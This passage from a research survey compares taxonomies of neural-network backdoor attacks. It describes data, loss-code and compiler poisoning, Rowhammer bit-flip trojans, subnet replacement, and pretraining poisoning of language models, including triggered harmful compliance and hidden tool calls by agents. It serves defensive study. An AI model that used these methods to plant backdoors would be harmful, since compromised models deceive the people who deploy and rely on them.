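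The attack had an ASR of 100% on four image tasks and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the module had a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 labels. BadNets was much less effective with several targets, and its ASR was 52.3% with eight targets on a traffic-sign task.

Non-poisoning-based attacks can still involve training. Tang and colleagues call their method "training-free" because it does not retrain the target network, but they trained the module on 4,368 trigger patterns and on other inputs that it had to ignore. Li and colleagues discuss an unrelated attack, also called TrojanNet, which activates its backdoor through a secret rearrangement of the weights. They classify it as weights-oriented, though its attacker trains the network on both a normal and a malicious task.

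Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the whole backdoor in the architecture. They connected the input image to a late layer of the network and added a fixed calculation that gives a large number when the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard. That number disrupts the layers that follow. The calculation contains no weights, so training can't change it.

They compared three attacks on CIFAR-10, choosing the best of 50 models for each. The figures below show accuracy when the user runs the attacker's model as delivered. With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%.

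| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

In a harder test, the user kept the architecture but discarded the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. Retraining removed the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors. With the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and the network labelled everyone as Will Smith. Accuracy on images without the checkerboard fell modestly.

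The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith as the wrong answer in advance, because that answer depends on weights that the user had not yet trained. The attack fits Li and colleagues' category of structure-modified attacks but not their definition of backdoor risk, which requires a target label. A user can also inspect the architecture and reject it if it has an unexplained path from the input to a late layer, although this is harder with the irregular architectures that automated design tools produce.

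Not all structure-modified attacks are this persistent. Training from scratch would leave Tang and colleagues' 32 neurons in place, but should erase what they had learned about the triggers. Standard benchmarks are little help in comparing such cases because, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream resource labels the malicious parts of a network's structure in detail.

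### Attacks that cross the line

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the code that calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. As training runs, the altered code makes copies of the current examples, adds the trigger and gives them the attacker's label. It then replaces the normal loss with

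ℓ = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m*,

where ℓ_m is the loss on the real task and ℓ_m* is the loss on the triggered copies. This has the same form as Li and colleagues' objective. The attacker never sees the data or the model, and so cannot choose suitable values for α₀ and α₁ beforehand. The code works them out during training.

On ImageNet, a network trained with this code had a clean accuracy of 65.3%, the same as without the attack, and gave the attacker's label to 99% of triggered images. The poisoned examples exist only while the code is running, so inspecting the stored dataset won't reveal the attack, though a careful review of the code could.

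Researchers have classified loss-code poisoning in at least five ways:

- Li and colleagues include it among poisoning-based attacks.
- Wu and colleagues call it training-controllable, even though the attacker cannot watch the training or adjust the code once it is in use.
- Hong and colleagues treat "code poisoning" and data poisoning as the two forms of poisoning, and contrast both with handcrafted weights.
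- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) does the reverse, grouping it with handcrafted weights and contrasting both with data poisoning.
- Gao and colleagues give it a category of its own, and think it threatens the widest range of victims because it tampers with shared machine-learning code.

Malicious data ordering is even harder to classify. A training algorithm normally draws small batches of examples at random and adjusts the model's weights after each batch. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2021 that an attacker who controls this selection can plant a backdoor using only clean data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the attack in a separate category for data sampling, while Li and colleagues count it as clean-label poisoning.

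Yet none of the images or labels is false. The poisoning rate is zero, and Li and colleagues' backdoor risk cannot be calculated because the training set has no poisoned part. BackdoorBench's definitions do not fit well either, because the attacker controls part of the training process but does not need to control the data's contents.

The terms are just as confusing in a more ordinary case, where a publisher downloads a clean language model, fine-tunes it on poisoned examples and uploads the result. BadEdit calls this "weight poisoning" and distinguishes it from data poisoning. The TrojAI report uses almost the same term, "model weight poisoning", for attacks that skip the data and change the weights directly. Li and colleagues classify an example by Kurita and others inconsistently. Their introduction lists it as an alternative to directly poisoning the training samples, but the main text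 discusses it under poisoning-based attacks.

*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) gives a clearer answer for this case by separating "model-supply" attacks, in which the attacker releases a finished model, from poisoning-based attacks, in which the attacker adds examples to the victim's training set. By this distinction, the publisher's attack is model-supply, as are handcrafted weights and added modules. But the paper also says that model-supply attackers have full control over training, which is not true of someone who edits a downloaded model.

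### Three questions behind one split

Asking whether the attacker changed the data or the model combines three questions: what the attacker altered, what contains the backdoor when the model runs, and what the victim receives. The same attack often has a different answer to each.

| Attack | What the attacker altered | What carries the backdoor | What the victim receives | Li and colleagues' category |
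|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label images | Training images | Weights | Training data | Poisoning |
| Handcrafted weights | Weights | Weights | Finished model | Weights |
| BadEdit | Weights | Weights | Finished model | Weights |
| Added module | Structure | Module and its weights | Finished model | Structure |
| Architectural backdoor | Structure | Structure | Model code, with or without weights | Structure |
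| Loss code | Training code | Weights | Training code | Poisoning |
| Data ordering | Order of examples | Weights | Clean data in a chosen order | Poisoning |
| Publisher's fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data, and through them the weights | Weights | Finished model | Poisoning |

The four poisoning attacks in the table reach their victims in four different forms, but in all of them the backdoor entered the weights through training. "Poisoning-based" therefore describes how the backdoor got there, and the victim may not have any poisoned data to look for.

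A victim who trains on data from the attacker can search the training set for poisoned examples, but one who gets a trained model from the attacker has to examine the model instead, because that is all they received.

Discarding the weights and retraining on clean data with clean code removes every backdoor in the table except the architectural one, which is in the architecture, not the weights. Retraining on the same poisoned images or with the same altered loss code will plant the backdoor again, so the victim has to find out what the attacker originally altered.

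## At which stage was the backdoor planted?

A defender needs to know when an attacker made a change as well as what they changed, because a check made before the change will miss it. Many surveys therefore sort backdoor attacks by the stage of the machine-learning pipeline at which they occur. Some schemes have three stages and the most detailed has 24 insertion points, but attacks that happen in several steps are hard to place even in that one.

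### Six attack surfaces

Gao and colleagues divide attacks into six attack surfaces, each affecting one or two stages of the pipeline.

| Attack surface | How the attacker gets in | When the change happens |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | The user installs a machine-learning framework or library that the attacker has altered | Before training, with effects during training |
| Outsourcing | The user hires the attacker to train a model | Training |
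| Pretrained | The user downloads the attacker's model and builds on it | Before the user's own training |
| Data collection | The user gathers data from volunteers or the web | Data collection and preparation |
| Collaborative learning | The attacker is one of many participants who train a shared model | Training, through a participant's data or weights |
| Post-deployment | The attacker reaches the machine that runs the model | After deployment |

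In federated learning, the most common kind of collaborative learning, a server sends a shared model to many participants, who train it on their own data and return the new weights. The server combines these weights, for instance by averaging them, and starts another round without seeing the data. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which a single malicious participant gave the shared model a backdoor with an ASR of 100% in one round, though the backdoor weakened as training went on.

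Only some of the six names, such as "data collection" and "post-deployment", refer to a stage. "Code poisoning" refers to what the attacker altered. "Outsourcing" refers to a business relationship, and so in effect does "pretrained", since it describes a user who relies on somebody else's model. A hired trainer could poison the images, edit the finished weights or do both, so a customer who knows that a backdoor came from outsourcing has reason to distrust the trainer but still doesn't know which stage to check.

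The categories also overlap. Gao and colleagues list BadNets in both the outsourcing and pretrained categories. They put the Trojaning Attack, which retrains a published model, in the pretrained category but say it partly belongs to outsourcing. They discuss Chen and colleagues' face recognition attack under outsourcing, although data collection fits better because the attacker only had to contribute images.

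### Three injection stages

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* sorts attacks into three "injection stages". The attacker can poison the training data, modify the weights after training, or act during inference, when the finished model processes new inputs. The survey counts attacks on federated learning as post-training because the malicious participant sends altered weights, even though the shared model is still in training.

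The third stage is the most confusing. One of its main examples is the input-aware attack, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. The survey also lists this attack under data poisoning, which makes sense because the attacker plants the backdoor during training and only the trigger arrives at inference. Every backdoor needs a trigger at inference, so if that were enough to put an attack in the third stage, every backdoor attack would belong there. The third stage also includes image perturbations that work without any access to training, where the attacker may not have planted a backdoor at all.

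*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses "inference stage" differently, for attacks that change the weights of a model already in use, as opposed to training-stage attacks. Its own attack, OneFlip, is an inference-stage attack in this sense. The vision survey discusses OneFlip under post-training modification and reserves "inference stage" for attacks that act through the input.

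### Twenty-four places to insert a backdoor

Clifford and colleagues avoid some of these problems by describing the pipeline in much more detail. Their map has 24 insertion points, lettered A to X, and 24 inspection points, numbered 1 to 24. They fall roughly into six groups:

| Part of the pipeline | Where an attacker can act | Where a defender can look |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A–F: collection, cleaning, splitting, preprocessing and sampling | 1–7: the data after each of these steps |
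| Architecture | G: its design | 8–9: its settings and code |
| Compilation | H–L: successive translations towards machine code | 10–13: the compiler's source code and the intermediate versions of the model |
| Training and weights | M–R: initial weights, training settings, training, trained weights, optimisation, optimised weights | 14–17: initial weights, training settings, trained weights, optimised weights |
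| Deployed system | S–W: hardware, runtime software, runtime model, machine code, operating system | 18–22: the same five parts |
| Use | X: inputs | 23–24: inputs, and the model's outputs for given inputs |

Suppose a data contributor stamps the corner mark from BadNets on some images. The stamped images enter at A, and a defender can look for them at 1. If they survive cleaning, they remain at 2, in the training data at 4, after preprocessing at 6, and in the batches at 7. After training, the backdoor is in the weights, at 16 and 17, while the architecture and compiler remain clean. An attacker who controls preprocessing could add the same mark at E instead, and a defender would then see only clean images from 1 to 4.

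Poisoned data isn't always recognisable at the stage where it enters. In an image-scaling attack, which Gao and colleagues place under data collection, the attacker alters a large photograph so that it turns into a different picture when the software shrinks it to the size the model needs. For example, a person may label the photograph as a sheep when the model will receive a picture of a wolf. The attacker alters the photograph at A, but the wolf doesn't appear until 6.

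A tampered compiler leaves evidence in different places. Clifford and colleagues' own attack, ImpNet, alters the model just before the compiler translates it from a high-level description into lower-level code. This step is best placed at I. A defender can look for the malicious code in the compiler's source at 10, if it is available, or look for its effects in the intermediate versions at 11 to 13 and the machine code at 21. The data, architecture and weights, at 1 to 9 and 14 to 17, are all clean.

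The third case, an attacker who changes weights in the computer's memory while the model is running, is harder to place. The optimised weights (R), the hardware (S) and the operating system (W) each fit in part, depending on how the attacker reaches the memory. A defender who checks the stored weights at 17, the obvious place to look, will find nothing wrong, because the attacker changed only the copy in memory. The map has no separate points for the stored weights and the loaded ones.

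The map also leaves out compilation of the software used for training, as Clifford and colleagues acknowledge. It has no numbered inspection point for reviewing the training code, though code review is the most promising way to catch Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code, which would enter at O, the training itself.

### A backdoor added by the compiler

ImpNet adds a small trigger detector to the model during compilation. If the detector finds the trigger, a switch replaces the normal output with the attacker's. Tang and colleagues' added module works similarly, but with ImpNet the extra parts never appear in the architecture the user sees.

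The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a sequence of ones and zeros, called a mask. The backdoor activates if some value A appears in a stretch of the input at every position where the mask has a one and nowhere else in that stretch. With the mask 1001, for example, the trigger would be any word, then two other words, then the first word again. The attacker does not have to fix A in advance. In Clifford and colleagues' text example, A is the word "and", and a filter for harmful text passes a threatening message if the "and"s in it are spaced to match the mask.

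The same mask works with blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. The attacker can use them to add the trigger to any existing text, but they are easier for a defender to spot. For images, the attacker picks a low-contrast area of 10 by 10 pixels and changes its colours by the smallest possible step, a change that a person cannot see.

Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses needed to find it when the style of trigger is known. If a text trigger uses Q distances and each can be from 1 to K words, its entropy is

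E = log₂(K^Q) bits.

In the example, K is 9 and Q is 7, which gives just over 22 bits. The pattern never occurred in a dataset of Wikipedia articles. A 10 × 10 pixel image trigger, with one bit for each pixel in each of three colour channels, has 300 bits.

ImpNet had an attack success rate of 100% and did not reduce clean accuracy. These figures are not quite comparable with those for poisoned models, because poisoned models have to learn the trigger from examples, while ImpNet's detector follows an exact rule. On clean inputs, the original model's output passes through unchanged. This makes ImpNet stealthier than most backdoors, which preserve overall accuracy but may change individual answers.

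Since the data and weights are clean, inspecting them cannot reveal ImpNet, and retraining doesn't help if the user compiles the new model with the same compiler. Before deployment, a defender can then only try inputs and watch the outputs, which is hopeless against a 300-bit trigger. The text trigger is much weaker, because a defender who knew its style and the values of K and Q would have 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) patterns to try, which is many but not impossible for a computer to test. Clifford and colleagues describe its 22 bits as enough against a "casual defender".

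Clifford and colleagues also looked for the backdoor in the machine code of the language model BERT. The compiler had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions partly indicated what they did, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove the names. They conclude that a defender could find the backdoor this way only with precise knowledge of the attack.

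The checks a defender can make depend on how the tampered compiler reached them. If the attacker proposes new code for an open-source compiler, a careful reviewer could find the backdoor by reading each line. A user who installs a compiler without its source code cannot do that, and one who downloads a compiled model does not have the compiler at all. Either user could run the model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input, and compare the outputs. The noise would break this version of the trigger, but the check doubles the computation, and the attacker could design a more robust trigger.

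### Changing the weights of a deployed model

An attacker can also plant the backdoor while the model is in use. Computer memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row so often that it disturbs the charges in the neighbouring row and flips some bits there from 0 to 1 or back. The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model, which can happen when strangers share a cloud server.

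Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, worked out how to plant a backdoor this way, in an attack called the Targeted Bit Trojan. The attacker prepares it on a copy of the model:

1. Find the neurons that most affect the label the attacker wants.
2. Calculate a trigger that makes those neurons respond strongly.
3. Adjust the weights that connect these neurons to the output, so that triggered images get the attacker's label and clean images keep their own.
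4. Compare the old and new weights bit by bit to get a list of bits to flip.

On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 88 million weight bits, flipping 84 bits was enough for an ASR of 91.93% on CIFAR-10. The 84-bit figure is often quoted, but those flips also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 82.28%, which an owner would probably notice. With 413 flips, ASR was 93.23% and clean accuracy was 89.09%. On ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues report an ASR of 99.98%, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' remark that ASR fell noticeably there.

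Rakin and colleagues did not attack physical memory, an omission that Gao and colleagues point out. They relied on earlier work to argue that Rowhammer could flip the chosen bits. The omission is serious because the cells that Rowhammer can flip are scattered unpredictably through memory, and an attacker needs one at the position of every chosen bit.

OneFlip avoids this problem by flipping only one bit. It attacks models that store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, in which a single bit can change the value a lot. Li, Meng and colleagues give the example of a weight of 0.75 that becomes 1.5. If the neuron feeding that weight normally outputs 0.1, the flip only raises its contribution from 0.075 to 0.15, and the model's answer should stay the same. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the neuron's output to 10, which makes the contribution 15, enough to determine the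 answer. OneFlip chooses the bit before designing the trigger, whereas most earlier attacks started with a trigger and searched for bits to match it.

Across four image datasets, OneFlip averaged an attack success rate of 99.6% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. The earlier methods it was compared with needed tens or hundreds of bit flips and worked on quantized models, which store weights as small whole numbers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* later introduced a one-flip attack for quantized models as well.

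Bit flips also work on larger models. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacked two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. It flipped 60 bits to make one channel inside the model respond to a red mug, and 8 more in a single weight to amplify that response. One model's success rate on a set of tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.9% when the mug was in view, but hardly changed when it wasn't. Mugs of other colours had less effect, although an orange one lowered the rate to between 65% and 83%.

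The attack success rate (ASR) was between 90.22% and 100% across both models and four sets of tasks. This ASR is based on how far the trigger reduces task success, so it isn't comparable with the share of images that get an attacker's label. Zhao and colleagues cite Rowhammer as a motivation but do not describe flipping these bits in real memory, where 68 precise flips would be much harder than one.

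Planting a backdoor this way requires flipping particular bits. When Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 bits at random, the robot failed every task with or without the mug, so the model was broken rather than backdoored. *SBFA* (2025) presents an attack that can ruin a large language model with a single flip, but it needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor either.

Another way to alter a deployed model, besides Rowhammer, is subnet replacement. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced a narrow path through a network with a small network trained to give a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. They wrote the small network's weights over those of the original path, cut its links to the rest of the model by setting them to zero, and connected it to the target label. The attacker only has to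 know the architecture, so the same prepared weights work on any model with that architecture.

Qi and colleagues report a median ASR above 99% on CIFAR-10 for each of the four architectures they tried. The median loss in clean accuracy ranged from 0.24 percentage points for the large VGG-16 to 9.37 for the compact MobileNet-V2, where the overwritten path makes up more of the network.

Qi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on computers in their laboratory. An attacker with access to the model's file can overwrite part of it, but a user could notice the change by comparing the file with a known good copy. They therefore intercepted the operating system's file-opening functions on Windows and Linux, so that the program loaded altered weights while the original file stayed intact. Comparing files would not reveal a Rowhammer attack either. *BitHydra* (2025), which uses bit flips to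 make language models more expensive to run, describes how an attacker can corrupt the copy in memory while the file on disk remains clean.

An attacker who can edit the model file can change many more weights. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), an AI agent backdoored two models that answer questions about images by editing 57,447 weights in one and 404,113 in the other. That was less than 0.02% of the weights, but far too many to change with Rowhammer.

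### Four moments in one attack

Developers often quantize a trained model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. According to Clifford and colleagues, Ma and others showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit this step. Their backdoor stays dormant until the model is quantized, then reaches an average ASR of 99.7% with no loss of clean accuracy.

Calling this a training attack is correct in that the attacker prepares the weights before release. But a user who tests the full-precision model with the exact trigger will see nothing wrong. It could equally be a deployment attack, since the backdoor starts working when the user optimises the model for deployment, except that the person who does the quantizing is innocent. The trouble is that a single stage label merges four moments:

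- **Preparation:** the attacker creates what the attack needs, such as poisoned images, special weights or a list of bits.
- **Insertion:** the attacker's change enters the victim's pipeline.
- **Activation:** the model becomes able to respond to the trigger. (The trigger itself may arrive much later.)
- **First detectability:** a defender with suitable access could first find evidence of the attack.

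The latent backdoor that Gao and colleagues describe is also planted at one stage and completed at another. The attacker picks a label that a published face recognition model does not have yet, such as a celebrity's name. They retrain the model with this label, link a trigger to the celebrity's features in one of the inner layers, and then remove the label. If a user later fine-tunes the model and adds the same celebrity, the fine-tuning completes the backdoor. Before that, a defence that checks each existing label for a trigger will miss it. The attack mostly fails if the user also retrains layers before the one that holds the link.

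| Attack | Preparation | Insertion | Activation | First detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner mark from a data contributor | Attacker stamps images | Images enter the dataset | Training | When the dataset arrives |
| Latent backdoor | Attacker retrains a published model | User downloads the model | User fine-tunes it with the missing label | For tests of its labels, after fine-tuning |
| Quantization backdoor | Attacker trains special weights | User downloads the model | User quantizes it | For tests of its outputs, after quantization |
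| ImpNet | Attacker alters a compiler | User compiles a model | Same moment as insertion | Before insertion, if the compiler's source is available |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | Attacker calculates the trigger and the bits | Attacker flips the bits in memory | Same moment as insertion | After the flips, in memory |

The stage at which a backdoor can first be detected depends on the defender as well as the attack. A user who suspects a quantization backdoor could detect it earlier by quantizing a copy of the model and testing that. Examining the full-precision weights more closely might also reveal something unusual. With ImpNet, a reviewer could find the malicious code before it affects any model.

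A stage label also leaves out the early steps of the TrojanNet attack that rearranges a model's weights. Gao and colleagues count this attack as post-deployment, but the attacker has to prepare the weights during training. Rearranging them when the model loads or runs can then turn a traffic-sign classifier into a face recogniser. The vision survey describes another two-step attack, in which the attacker trains a model so that a single bit flip will later activate a backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues do not count this attack as a backdoor, because the flip changes the answer for one chosen input rather than for every input with a trigger.

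The timing of a bit flip can also affect what a defender can find. Li, Meng and colleagues note that if an attacker flips the bit in the last stage of training, the saved model permanently contains the backdoor. An inspector could then find the altered weight in the file before deployment, which is impossible if the attacker flips the same bit later in memory.

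## Can attackers be ranked by their access?

Different people have access to different stages of the pipeline. A volunteer who uploads photographs can change a few training images, while a hired trainer can change almost everything about the network. Several surveys therefore rank backdoor attackers by their access. This ranking works for only some pairs of attackers, and an attacker with more access isn't always more dangerous.

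### Rankings in the surveys

Li and colleagues put three scenarios in order:

| What the user gets from the attacker | What the attacker can change | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | Everything |
| Training on the attacker's platform | The training data and training process | The trained model and the inference pipeline |
| A finished model | Everything except the inference pipeline | The inference pipeline, and the model if the user has its files |

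The inference pipeline is whatever the user does with new inputs, such as processing each image before the model receives it.

The attacker can do more, and the defender less, in each scenario further down the table. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for one scenario is also possible in the later ones. For example, a malicious platform can stamp triggers on images just as a dataset supplier can. Defences available in one scenario are also available in the earlier ones. A platform's customer can fine-tune the returned model on a small clean dataset, and so can someone who trained a model on a suspicious dataset. However, Gao and colleagues point out that customers often hire a trainer because they lack expertise or computing power, which also limits the defences they can use in practice.

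Guo and colleagues divide attackers into two levels of control. An attacker with full control is the trainer, who can poison the data, set the labels and choose the loss function and training settings. The user can then only test the finished model and watch its inputs and outputs. An attacker with partial control can interfere with only part of the training. They also distinguish attackers who label their own poisoned examples from those who must leave the labels to the legitimate trainer. Full control is narrower than the name suggests, because they exclude attackers who edit the weights after training, as well as all of federated learning.

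Gao and colleagues compare their six attack surfaces by the attacker's access to the architecture, weights and training data, by how freely the attacker can choose the trigger, and by attack success rate (ASR). Attackers hired to train the model do best, with full access, a free choice of trigger and a "very high" ASR. ASR is rated "high" for collaborative learning and "medium" for pretrained models, data collection and post-deployment attacks. These ratings date from 2020 and summarise papers that used different tasks and triggers. "Medium" now looks too low for post-deployment attacks, since OneFlip achieved an average ASR of 99.6% by flipping a single bit.

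### Comparing sets of capabilities

A stricter method is to list what each attacker can change. Attacker A outranks attacker B only if A can change everything B can, and something more. A can then always copy B's attack, as Li and colleagues' first conclusion requires.

The table below compares the access of seven attackers on an image classifier. It covers the last training run before deployment and the resulting model, but not what the attackers know. The data contributor supplies images that somebody else labels. The user of the publisher's model deploys it without further training.

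| Attacker | Training images | Labels | Shared training code | Weights before deployment | Architecture | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some | No | No | No | No | No |
| Labeller | No | Some | No | No | No | No |
| Federated-learning client | Some | Some | No | Own update | No | No |
| Code contributor | No | No | Part | No | No | No |
| Hired trainer | All | All | All | All | No | No |
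| Model publisher | All | All | All | All | Yes | No |
| Hardware attacker | No | No | No | No | No | Some |

This method ranks 11 of the 21 possible pairs of attackers. The publisher outranks the hired trainer, who outranks the federated-learning client, who outranks the data contributor and the labeller. The publisher and the trainer also outrank the code contributor.

The other ten pairs have no order. For example, a labeller who can't alter images could mislabel every photograph of someone wearing glasses, and a data contributor who can't change labels could carry out a clean-label attack, but neither could carry out the other's attack. An attacker who supplies both images and labels outranks them both. The labeller has no obvious place in Guo and colleagues' classification, because their attacker always begins by adding poisoned examples.

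The hardware attacker can't be ranked against the others in the table, because it is the only one that can change the weights after the owner's last check, and it can't change anything before then. Li and colleagues' three scenarios leave out the hardware attacker, the federated-learning client and the code contributor.

Even the order of Li and colleagues' own scenarios depends on what the user does next. Suppose the user fine-tunes the published model on their own data. The publisher chose the architecture and the starting weights but can't change the user's images, labels or training code. A trainer hired to do the fine-tuning can change all of those but not the architecture. The publisher no longer outranks anybody, and 15 of the 21 pairs can't be ranked. The original ranking depends on "the training data" referring to the same dataset in each scenario, but here the publisher and the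 trainer control different datasets.

The code contributor is hard to place for another reason. When altered loss code runs, it can add triggers to images and change their labels, but the table lists its author as unable to do either. If everything the code can do counts as the author's access, the code contributor has nearly as much access as the hired trainer. The main difference is that the trainer can watch the results and make adjustments.

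Ranking attackers by their access to one victim leaves out how many victims they can reach. Gao and colleagues judge that code poisoning requires the least access of their six attack surfaces, since the attacker sees neither the data nor the model, yet could reach the most victims. They also describe its attack success rate as high. A post-deployment attacker usually has to know the model's architecture and weights and get a program onto the right machine, and may then reach only the models running there.

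### How much does a data contributor need to add?

Data contributors are near the bottom of these rankings, but some need to change very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 language models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the text and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number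 of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

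The increase was above 200 for every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

In two other experiments, the number of poisoned examples affected ASR more than their share of the training data. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference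 to ASR.

A threat model in which the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data therefore makes attacks on large models look harder than they are. At 0.1%, the attacker has to supply more text each time the dataset grows. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker needs no more of them for a larger dataset and has more places to put them.

The figure of 250 is less general. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning that turns a model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

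### Results for harder backdoors

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the full results of a harder test, the file-path attack on command-line agents. The attack poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents. Against the largest model, it succeeded 50.9% of the time with a single attempt, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 92.7% of the time.

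With only 250 documents, the finished agents did not produce the command in any of the five set-ups Hu and colleagues tried. These covered three sizes of model and two kinds of trigger, with one run of each.

This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the behaviour was more complicated and the backdoor had to survive more training. The documents were also shorter. Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with an average of 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so Hu and colleagues' 250 documents contained about an eighth as much poisoned text.

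Hu and colleagues' results do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset matters more for this attack. With a rare character string as the trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 0.8% of the time on a model with 4 billion parameters and a larger dataset. These figures come from single runs, and chance plays a large part in the results. When they trained the larger model three times at the 0.1% poisoning rate, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

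The clearest support for a fixed number comes from fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the attacker wanted an agent to make a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common at about 1,000. Even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data, they were barely enough to have an effect. Clean data kept the backdoor from activating when the trigger was absent, so an attacker who adds more poisoned examples than there are clean ones risks revealing the backdoor.

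The number also depends on the trigger. In Kaneko's experiments, models had to respond only when several strings appeared together. With ten strings, most runs missed the target even with 10,000 examples. The evidence so far suggests that each backdoor has its own threshold, with 250 documents applying to only one kind, and that these thresholds may change little as the dataset grows.

### What does access to web data cost?

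The cost of an attack depends on how the attacker gets documents into the training set, as well as on how many are needed. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. An attacker can buy an address on the list and replace the content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate by Carlini and others that this type of attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for about $60. Chen and colleagues' face recognition attack succeeded at a similar poisoning rate.

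Carlini and others also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues equate this with about 0.27% of DOLMA, a dataset for training language models, so Wikipedia would make up about 4% of DOLMA. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in a later version, Dolma 3. Wikipedia's share of tokens may differ from its share of documents, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

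Graf and colleagues considered an attacker with even less access, who can only post comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training set in three steps:

1. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had a comment section.
2. When they replaced existing comments in saved copies of these pages with their own text, 71.9% of the new comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
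3. About 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. By the same calculation, the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main attack would require nearly 400 million pages.

The estimate of 190,000 pages combines two different kinds of poison. The comments averaged 37.5 words and looked like ordinary questions and answers, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents were much longer and full of random tokens. Graf and colleagues found that gibberish attacks did not survive when developers used a language model to rewrite their training text, but about two thirds of false claims about companies survived. They also tried placing poison in advertisements, which failed because web crawlers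 did not save the adverts' text.

### The same access at different prices

In image classification, the price depends heavily on the attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, assume that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the amount of data they compromise, since each extra account needs maintaining and has to get past moderators. They measure a model's "resistance point", the poisoning rate at which backdoor accuracy is about halfway between its lowest and highest values. For CIFAR-10, they found the following resistance points before and after choosing training settings that make backdoors harder to learn:

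| Attack | Ordinary settings | Resistant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Large pattern covering 5% of the image | 0.006% (3 images) | 0.032% (16 images) |
| Clean-label attack | 0.018% (9 images) | 0.066% (33 images) |
| Pattern with two target labels | 0.053% (27 images) | 0.143% (72 images) |
| Single pixel | 0.194% (97 images) | 0.588% (294 images) |
| Pattern that changes size and position | 0.256% (128 images) | 0.776% (388 images) |

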